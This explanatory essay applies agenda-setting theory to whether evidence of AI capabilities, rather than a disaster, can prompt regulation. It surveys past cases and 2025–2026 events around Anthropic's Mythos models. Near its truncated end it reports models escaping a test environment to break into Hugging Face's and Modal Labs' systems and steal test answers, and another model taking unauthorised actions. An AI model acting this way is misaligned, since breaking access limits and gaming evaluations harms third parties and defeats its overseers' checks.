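# Can evidence of AI capabilities, rather than a disaster, open the way to AI regulation?

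## How do problems reach a government's agenda, and does it take a disaster?

Agenda setting is the process by which a government comes to treat one problem, among many, as something it must deal with. Political scientists distinguish two ways a problem can get there. An indicator, which is a measurement such as a count of disease cases, may show the problem growing over months or years. A focusing event, such as an oil spill, may expose it suddenly. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because much of the evidence about its gravest risks comes from indicators: benchmark scores that climb from year to year, tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and reports in which experts weigh the results. These capability indicators concern what AI systems can do rather than harm they have already done.

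Many people who work on AI policy doubt that evidence of AI capabilities will be enough to bring about regulation. They expect serious rules only after a warning shot, meaning an event caused by AI that falls short of the worst outcome but makes people take the larger risk seriously. If they are right, years of careful testing will do little to bring about rules until something goes wrong. Their doubt applies to politics in general, and political scientists have decades of oil spills, nuclear accidents and epidemics to check it against.

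### Three streams and a window

Most research on the subject starts from the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, traces the framework to the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people move more or less independently and meet partly by chance. In Kingdon's framework, officials rarely notice a problem, compare solutions and pick the best in that order.

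Kingdon divided the agenda-setting process into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts, civil servants and advocates work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in who holds office. The streams usually run separately, but occasionally a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. This opens a policy window, a short period when the proposal can be adopted. Using the window takes a policy entrepreneur, a person or organisation willing to spend a great deal of time and energy persuading officials that a particular solution fits a current problem. Because windows close fast, the entrepreneur usually needs to have the solution ready beforehand.

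Officials notice problems through indicators, focusing events, or feedback on existing programmes, such as an evaluation showing that a policy does not work. Kingdon wrote that "data do not speak for themselves" (quoted in DeLeo, *Information Matters…Sometimes*). Someone has to argue that a rising number is bad and that a government could do something about it. Others can argue the reverse, and DeLeo describes organised interests fighting over which statistic the government will accept as the measure of a problem. Kingdon also thought that numbers and feedback often fail to win attention by themselves, and that problems need "a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*) from a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or something that happens to a policymaker personally.

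Attention to a problem also doesn't guarantee a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research that splits Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, officials take up a problem together with a proposal. In the decision window, someone has to assemble the votes, and a proposal that was widely discussed a month earlier can still fail because of vetoes, party dynamics or the size of majorities. Counting hearings and headlines as regulation would therefore overstate the effect of both disasters and evidence of AI capabilities.

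The framework assumes that a worked-out solution already exists. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that this assumption fails when officials know very little about the problem. After a focusing event, officials may act anyway, using a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection). The argument is theoretical and its hypotheses are untested. Where data are scarce, they expect a problem to stay among experts until an event or a persistent advocate draws wider attention to it, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to regulate on indicators alone. More data may not settle the matter, because once people agree that there is something to measure, they can start to disagree about what the measurements mean.

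### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term loosely. The definition researchers now use comes from *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Each clause of the definition matters.

The event is sudden, so officials can plausibly say nobody saw it coming. It is also relatively rare, since people come to treat a harm that recurs every week as a statistic. People can reasonably describe the event as "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest", so the problem has identifiable victims who may organise. Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", so officials and lobbyists have no head start in deciding how to describe it.

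The clause about future harms is the important one for AI. An event that killed nobody can qualify if it shows convincingly that many people could have died. Kingdon's version is broader, since a powerful symbol can push a problem onto the agenda without an accident. So neither author requires a catastrophe, and a startling demonstration of what an AI system can do might satisfy most of Birkland's definition. The last clause would be the hardest to meet, because a developer normally learns of a test result first and may tell officials well before the public.

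Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will focus attention. The word also guards against the circular argument of calling an event focusing because a law followed, then crediting the event with the law. Two accidents in the book had different results. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been stuck on oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, but the outrage broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act passed in 1990. Ten years before the spill, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, but Congress passed nothing on the scale of the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland attributes the difference to the kind of damage, which was highly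 visible in Alaska and intangible in Pennsylvania, and to the politics of nuclear power, which had already polarised. Two accidents are too few to show which of these mattered more. It must also have helped that Congress already had oil-spill bills to work from.

Many other events resemble Three Mile Island. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but rarely change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to the conflict around guns. When an issue divides people sharply, each camp uses the moment to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's. They also cite research finding that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, but that experience accumulated over several events does. So even among people who study disasters, few would promise that a disaster will lead to a law.

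### Bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19

Disease outbreaks make a good test of indicators because authorities count cases regularly and few people dispute the counts. DeLeo's 2018 study of American policy on pandemic influenza and Ebola found that how fast cases accumulate matters a great deal, though not in the direction most people would guess.

From 2004 to 2007, bird flu caused small outbreaks in Southeast Asia. It never infected more than 120 people a year or turned into a strain that could cause a pandemic. But cases kept appearing, which sustained the fear of a larger outbreak and gave specialists time to draft measures and advocates time to gather votes. Congress passed two binding laws to prepare for a pandemic that had not happened. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (2005) shields vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits over drugs made to fight a pandemic strain, and the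 Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (2006) puts the health secretary in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies.

Cases of swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, by contrast, rose within weeks or months to many times the level of earlier outbreaks, and both diseases quickly reached the agenda. According to DeLeo, few new national laws or programmes followed, because there was no time for entrepreneurs to mobilise or for the streams to join. In *Data Matters…Sometimes* (2017), a shorter version of the same summary, DeLeo adds that officials were more concerned with managing the crisis than with new legislation.

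This is the best evidence that an indicator can produce law without a catastrophe. But DeLeo is clear that policymakers often ignore slow indicators, as Congress largely did with the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. The finding is only that when a slow indicator does get their attention, substantive change is more likely than after a fast one. The bird flu case is also not a clean test, because anthrax attacks in 2001, SARS in 2003 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had all made legislators think about emergency preparedness, and the 2006 act built on programmes that Congress had created in 2002 after the anthrax letters. The record on Ebola is in some dispute. DeLeo and colleagues, writing in 2021, cite the same 2018 study for the statement that both avian influenza and Ebola triggered "fairly robust policy change" in Congress, which is hard to reconcile with DeLeo's own summary of the study. The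 discrepancy may come from the emergency Ebola funds of about $5.4 billion that Congress voted in December 2014, which count as a policy change under some definitions but not others.

In the 2021 paper, DeLeo and colleagues extended the question to COVID-19. For each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted mentions of several new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the record of floor debate in Congress, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of *New York Times* stories. They then used a regression suited to count data to test whether these mentions rose and fell with worldwide cases in six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks. COVID-19 cases were associated with far more mentions in both places. SARS cases were too, though the link with Congress was weak. Bird flu cases were associated with more mentions in Congress but not clearly with more newspaper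 coverage. Bird flu typically varied by only about eight cases a quarter worldwide, so Congress can hardly have been reacting to the size of the toll. Swine flu cases had no clear association with mentions in either place, and cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic had one only with newspaper mentions, which somewhat weakens the idea that fast outbreaks always reach Congress. All of these are correlations, and the COVID-19 figures cover only nine months.

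COVID-19 dominated the agenda even though it only partly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it took weeks to reach the United States, spread worldwide, and was known to health officials before the public. Congress enacted eleven laws on it between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Nearly all paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none reformed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between indicators and focusing events. When cases rise fast enough, people stop following the count and respond to the pandemic as a single event, with milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death. They propose sorting cases by how fast the indicator grows and how long the effects last.

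| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Cases mount gradually | Ebola in the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in Washington | Bird flu: time to prepare, and preparedness laws |
| Cases mount rapidly | SARS in 2003 and most natural disasters: a burst of attention that fades | COVID-19: lasting attention and several windows, used mostly for relief |

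According to the paper, an issue can move from one category to another, and neither speed nor duration is enough to change policy. If AI test scores rise slowly for years and then jump within a few months, they could affect a legislature much as an accident does, leaving it just as little time to write good rules.

### Four technologies

Disease counts have an advantage over most indicators because public health has a long tradition of trusting its numbers. DeLeo warns against assuming that other fields share this tradition. Four technologies whose worst dangers lay in the future are a harder test.

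The ozone layer is the most commonly cited case of governments acting on evidence alone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed the damage when the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut anything. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to halve the consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons.

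Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole was a focusing event that produced the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said it played no part in the talks because scientists could not yet explain it. They announced the decisive measurements from research flights only after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that, even if delegates kept the hole out of the talks, it made precaution persuasive in a way that computer models had not. The timing partly supports Litfin, since governments that had refused any cuts in early 1985 accepted deep ones thirty months later. But negotiations were already under way, and the chemical company DuPont had come to support international limits in 1986. Even if Litfin is right, the treaty did not need a disaster, because the hole was a measurement with no identifiable victims. The 1978 aerosol ban is a clearer example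 of regulation without a disaster. It was binding, rested on a theory and laboratory chemistry, and came seven years before anyone reported a hole.

Recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, faced softer rules. In July 1974 leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. No accident had occurred. The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976. These bound researchers it funded, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Some places went further, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed its own ordinance in 1977. Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. As experiments continued without mishap, the institutes relaxed the guidelines. Experts'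 concern about possible accidents was enough to bring about a pause and conditions on funding, but not a national statute.

In the case of nuclear testing, the effects of events and indicators are hard to separate. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the following years scientists measured radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. The nuclear powers began treaty talks in 1958 and observed an informal moratorium until 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then came close to causing a nuclear war. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a binding ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The measurements kept attention on fallout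 for years, but it would be an exaggeration to credit them alone for the treaty.

Climate change shows how slowly law can follow even clear evidence. The chemist Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and few indicators have been as steady or as clear. Political attention jumped in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate during a heatwave that warming had begun. The 1992 climate treaty contained no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound richer countries, but the United States never ratified it, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government set its own target. Some binding laws did follow, such as the European Union's carbon market (2005) and Britain's Climate Change Act (2008), but only decades after the evidence began to accumulate. DeLeo notes that conservative and industry groups scrutinise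 temperature records, hoping to undermine calls to act. Coal and oil also could not be replaced as cheaply as the propellant in spray cans. An indicator of danger from AI would likewise implicate an industry with a great deal of money at stake, so climate is the closer precedent in that respect.

These histories can't give a rate of success, because people remember ozone and Asilomar for what came of them, and nobody keeps a list of the alarming evidence that officials set aside. They do show that binding rules can come before a disaster. They also show how easy it is to misjudge a trigger's role. Three questions help to avoid that mistake with AI: whether the trigger was a capability indicator, an event that did harm, or an event that only revealed possible harm; whether it produced attention, voluntary measures such as the pause of 1974, or binding law; and whether the policy was already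 under way. A law that legislators had drafted before the trigger, and would probably have passed without it, is weak evidence for either side.

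## Has evidence of AI capabilities changed policy without a disaster?

Until 2022, American officials mostly treated progress in AI as a reason to invest and compete. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) counted the indicators and focusing events in 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total. Schiff coded an item as "traditional" if it concerned the economy, military competition, technical advances or experts' concerns, and "transformative" if it concerned unfairness, harm, protests or scandals. Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes hardly appeared.

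Capability indicators appeared in these documents, since technical advances count as traditional, but officials read them as news about growth and rivalry. Of the 63 documents, 57 also discussed ethics, often without proposing anything specific. Schiff coded the documents alone, almost all of them come from the executive branch, and the study defines a focusing event more loosely than Birkland does. The study is still a fair baseline, and neither visible harm nor visible progress had yet made the dangers of AI a federal priority.

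### The ChatGPT window

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and political attention rose within months. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. AI bills in the US Congress rose from 88 to 181 over the same two years.

Politicians did not necessarily lead the debate. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, with a marked rise from January 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Only three of the politicians' pieces made an argument about risk, and none concerned long-term or existential risk. This is a small sample from one country, but it fits the usual pattern in which experts raise a technical problem before parties do.

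ChatGPT is hard to place among the possible triggers because it was a product anyone could try, rather than a measurement or an accident. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) treats generative AI itself as a focusing event in Kingdon's framework to explain why large technology companies are gaining power over policy. ChatGPT partly fits that label. Its launch was sudden, and officials encountered it at the same time as everyone else, as Birkland's definition requires. But it had no identifiable victims, and people had to argue that it could lead to future harm. Some researchers and executives did so in an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in developing the largest language models. If one accepts their argument, ChatGPT was an event that revealed possible harm.

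Three policies followed in 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 30 required developers to give the Commerce Department the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold no existing model was known to have passed. The requirement, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, was binding but did not let the government stop a release. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several companies also voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do the testing.

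The European Union went furthest. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many things. National governments began drafting some before ChatGPT appeared, but the European Parliament wrote much stronger ones in 2023, and negotiators settled the text that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must now document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them in August 2026. For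 models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act is the best example of AI capabilities shaping binding law without a disaster, though a qualified one, because the EU would very likely have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed what went into the Act, and it did so quickly because a bill was already moving, much as Congress already had oil-spill bills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Nothing comparable happened in the United States, where Congress had no similar AI bill close to passage.

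### How the window narrowed

In the United States, the window closed because of politics, not because of an incident or a finding that AI was safer than people had feared. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), Trump called the order's reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices" and a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June, the American testing institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, Trump signed an order to curb state regulation. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for much of this, and had already helped defeat a safety bill in California.

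Capability indicators rose throughout this period. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, but by the spring of 2025 some completed tasks set for experts. If indicators drove policy by themselves, 2025 should have brought more policy. The record fits Kingdon's politics stream much better, since a change in who held office affected policy more than two years of rising scores did.

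*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that the policy window opened too early. In 2023, models could not yet do most of what advocates feared, so advocates had to describe future harms vividly. When evidence then suggested that models at the time gave little help with biological weapons, advocates who had relied on that danger lost credibility. Rules against a future harm also impose burdens immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life, which gives opponents time and reason to organise. Leicht thinks advocates should have used the window to build government institutes, which meet less resistance and would have authority when the next window opened.

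Part of this argument held up. Biden's executive order was revoked, while the American and British AI safety institutes survived under new names. But Leicht gives little weight to the EU's rules, which now bind the same companies, and concedes that the argument assumes danger will grow fairly smoothly, with warnings along the way. If danger rises suddenly instead, waiting for a better time to act could mean missing the only chance. Early policy can also produce work that proves useful later, as the White House found in 2026.

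### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the general public, largely because of its skill at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security. Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

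Anthropic's own benchmarks had largely stopped being useful by then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every challenge it attempted in one public set of hacking tests, so the set could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The company put more weight on what the model could do to real software. It also noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tie its safeguards to its models' capabilities, had not required it to hold the model back.

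A company that describes its own product as dangerously powerful may be advertising it, so outside tests are valuable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier one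 had failed.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Government institutes can add to what developers claim about their models because they have no product to sell, can run the same tests on rival companies' models, and can use years of results to judge whether a new score is a jump or continues the trend. They can also report their findings directly to other officials. Germany is planning such an institute. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the government's decision seems to concern mainly the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity, and the institute's exact scope is unsettled. The main weakness of the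 arrangement in Britain and the United States is that access to models depends on the developers' consent, or on a government not cutting foreigners off.

### The White House reverses course

In early May 2026, the Trump administration was discussing having the government review new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes the change to models that find security flaws very quickly, first Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched it. The Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency was already using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

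Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites an anonymous source who said that a framework for safety tests by the Pentagon had been in the works before Mythos. If so, Mythos can't have caused it. But that framework covered models that federal, state and local governments were going to use themselves, so the report offers little evidence about what prompted the more surprising proposal, which was to review models before companies released them to anyone. Much of that proposal was not new either, since Biden's order had already made developers hand over safety results. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was already in the policy stream, and Mythos gave officials a problem to attach it to.

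Industry pressure then weakened the plan. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, but cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days.

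The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, is voluntary for developers and cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. Its binding parts apply to federal agencies, which must strengthen their own defences and help coordinate the repair of software flaws. The NSA must also use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark, and that the order is therefore a stronger foundation than Biden's. That may be right, though a secret test is difficult for anyone outside government to check or contest.

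Ten days later, on June 12, the government acted far more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched the models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the statement, Anthropic had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find, and it knew of no harm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report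 that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive had prompted the directive.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 the government let a select group of American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. DW, the German broadcaster, cited a letter from the commerce secretary explaining that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including detecting and addressing security risks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the episode as volatile and warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need.

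This appears to be the strongest American case of evidence leading the government to compel a company to act, though the government's motives are in doubt. Users lost access to a commercial model because of a demonstration of possible misuse, with no known victim. But the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the law to punish a company they disliked. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that export rules are a strained fit for a model that people use over the internet.

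The feud can't explain everything, because the government treated OpenAI similarly. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the June 12 action no developer could safely refuse such a request. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. So within four months of the Mythos announcement, evidence of AI capabilities had contributed to considerable government control over AI companies. Congress had not explicitly authorised that control, and a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

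### Codes, and why cyber findings moved officials

In the latest case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers, and both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news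 site.

Here too, the policy was already under way. In 2022 the United States set 2035 as its target for moving federal systems to post-quantum encryption, and in 2024 it published the first standards. Governments had begun this costly change because of a forecast, since nobody had yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption. The AI findings sped up the change but have not so far produced any rule about AI. They also came after a summer and autumn of AI break-ins, so they are a less clean test than Mythos Preview of what officials will do without an incident.

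These findings moved officials when years of benchmark trends had not, partly because other people could check them. A benchmark score means little to a minister, and its link to harm is open to argument. But the maintainers of a widely used operating system can confirm a flaw in it within days, and they have to repair it whatever they think of AI. The potential victims were also easy to name, among them banks, hospitals, utilities and the government's own networks, so the findings came closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than any test score had.

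Officials could also give the problem to the thousands of people governments already employ to defend computer networks, who had familiar remedies for it. American agencies wanted to use Mythos themselves, which made its power easy to believe in. And hacking is a matter of national security, a traditional concern in Schiff's sense, so an administration that mocked "AI safety" could act on it without appearing to change its mind. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* goes further and argues that the June order was less of a shift than people claimed, because it continued Trump's habit of governing by broad executive discretion.

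Speed probably mattered too. The British results show a steep rise over two years, but most officials saw only the sudden announcement at the end and a company giving up sales to keep a product off the market. DeLeo and colleagues found something similar with epidemics, where an indicator that changes fast enough starts to work like an event. Other explanations are possible, including a public backlash against data centres that was straining Trump's relations with his own voters, and one episode is not enough to separate them. Evidence of other dangers from AI may not get the same response. If a test suggests that a model may deceive the people overseeing it, there is no flaw for a software company to patch the next week, and few governments have an agency that already considers the problem its job.

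## Would a harmful incident do more than a test result?

The hacking findings gave the White House a reason to control AI companies, but Congress passed nothing. People who expect serious rules only after a warning shot can fairly cite this as evidence. Their strongest argument starts with Leicht's point that preventing a future harm imposes immediate burdens, while few voters notice the benefit. Opponents can call the danger hypothetical as long as the evidence is a test result. After an incident has harmed people, opponents can no longer say that, and legislators who do nothing have to explain why.

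Some of the people most worried about AI reject this reasoning, though they don't put much faith in test results either.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

The best-known objection comes from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People look to each other to decide whether something is an emergency, and they all appear calm while doing so.

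Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful because it creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable", in the wording quoted by AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). It gives people little new information, since smoke is better evidence of a fire. But nobody loses face by leaving the building, because everyone knows that everyone else heard the bell. He argued that no AI milestone will work this way, because experts will disagree about what each one means.

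This argument counts against capability indicators, since a benchmark score is just another ambiguous sign of danger. It also counts against incidents, because people will wait to see how others react unless they have agreed beforehand that a certain event calls for action. The argument may be too strong, though, because governments did act on ozone and bird flu without a signal that everyone recognised.

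*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a small bug that engineers have already fixed. Early attempts by an AI to deceive or threaten people will also look clumsy, even funny. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023 and became a joke. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a string of earlier near misses, each of which had led people to believe the risk was tolerable.

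In August 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI listed eight conditions a warning shot would have to meet to lead to effective limits. The table applies them to a case in which AI carried out much of an attack on infrastructure.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a fair chance of happening | Yes: even without AI agents, attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 and caused fuel shortages in the United States in 2021 |
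| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Probably: AI agents already carry out most of the work in some attacks |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Depends on disruption to daily life: Americans noticed the fuel queues, but few people abroad remember the Ukrainian blackout |
| Sudden | It happens within a short time | Doubtful if attacks worsen gradually and people get used to them |
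| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Doubtful after years of warnings and films |
| Attributable | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly likely, though proof may come late |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Weak: victims may want more AI for defence, or blame a foreign enemy |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has advocates ready | Depends on preparation, whatever the event |

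Backlash is the hardest condition to meet here. A pandemic started with AI's help would be far more frightening, but it would probably not meet the attribution condition, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. Governments would also use AI to develop vaccines. The researchers conclude that a usable warning shot may never come. This conclusion supports their earlier preference for acting now, but their individual judgements are easy to check and mostly seem fair.

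A few famous cases, not chosen at random, give some support to the idea that preparation matters more than damage. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The fallout had crossed borders and clearly came from one place. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the Soviet Union as a member, and employed people who could draft a treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating but led only to a nonbinding action plan. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and which the United States has not joined. No international body for AI has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and standing.

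The public can also react strongly to events that have little to do with the technology being regulated. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which did not come from genetic engineering, among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. The European Union then effectively stopped approving new ones. A warning shot could therefore produce strict rules aimed at the wrong thing.

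Some campaigners object to hoping for a warning shot, because they find it callous and doubt that a warning shot would work. Suppose an AI running intensive-care machines began killing patients because it judged them better off dead. News would arrive one hospital at a time, with reports attributing the deaths to power cuts or faulty updates, and many people would have settled on another explanation by the time investigators found the cause. The public would need to understand the danger beforehand, which takes the same persuasion that campaigners would have to do without a disaster. A milder position is to hope for policy windows, whatever opens them, and to have proposals ready and credibility intact when one does open.

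Another argument from August 2026 is that past disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because a spill didn't threaten them personally. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, including them, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. That example is also evidence against the argument, since the governments that understood the bomb best raced to build it. The argument also depends on leaders believing in the danger, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky began with.

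### The break-ins of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system got out of a closed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second company whose systems the models entered. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's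 AI Security Institute.

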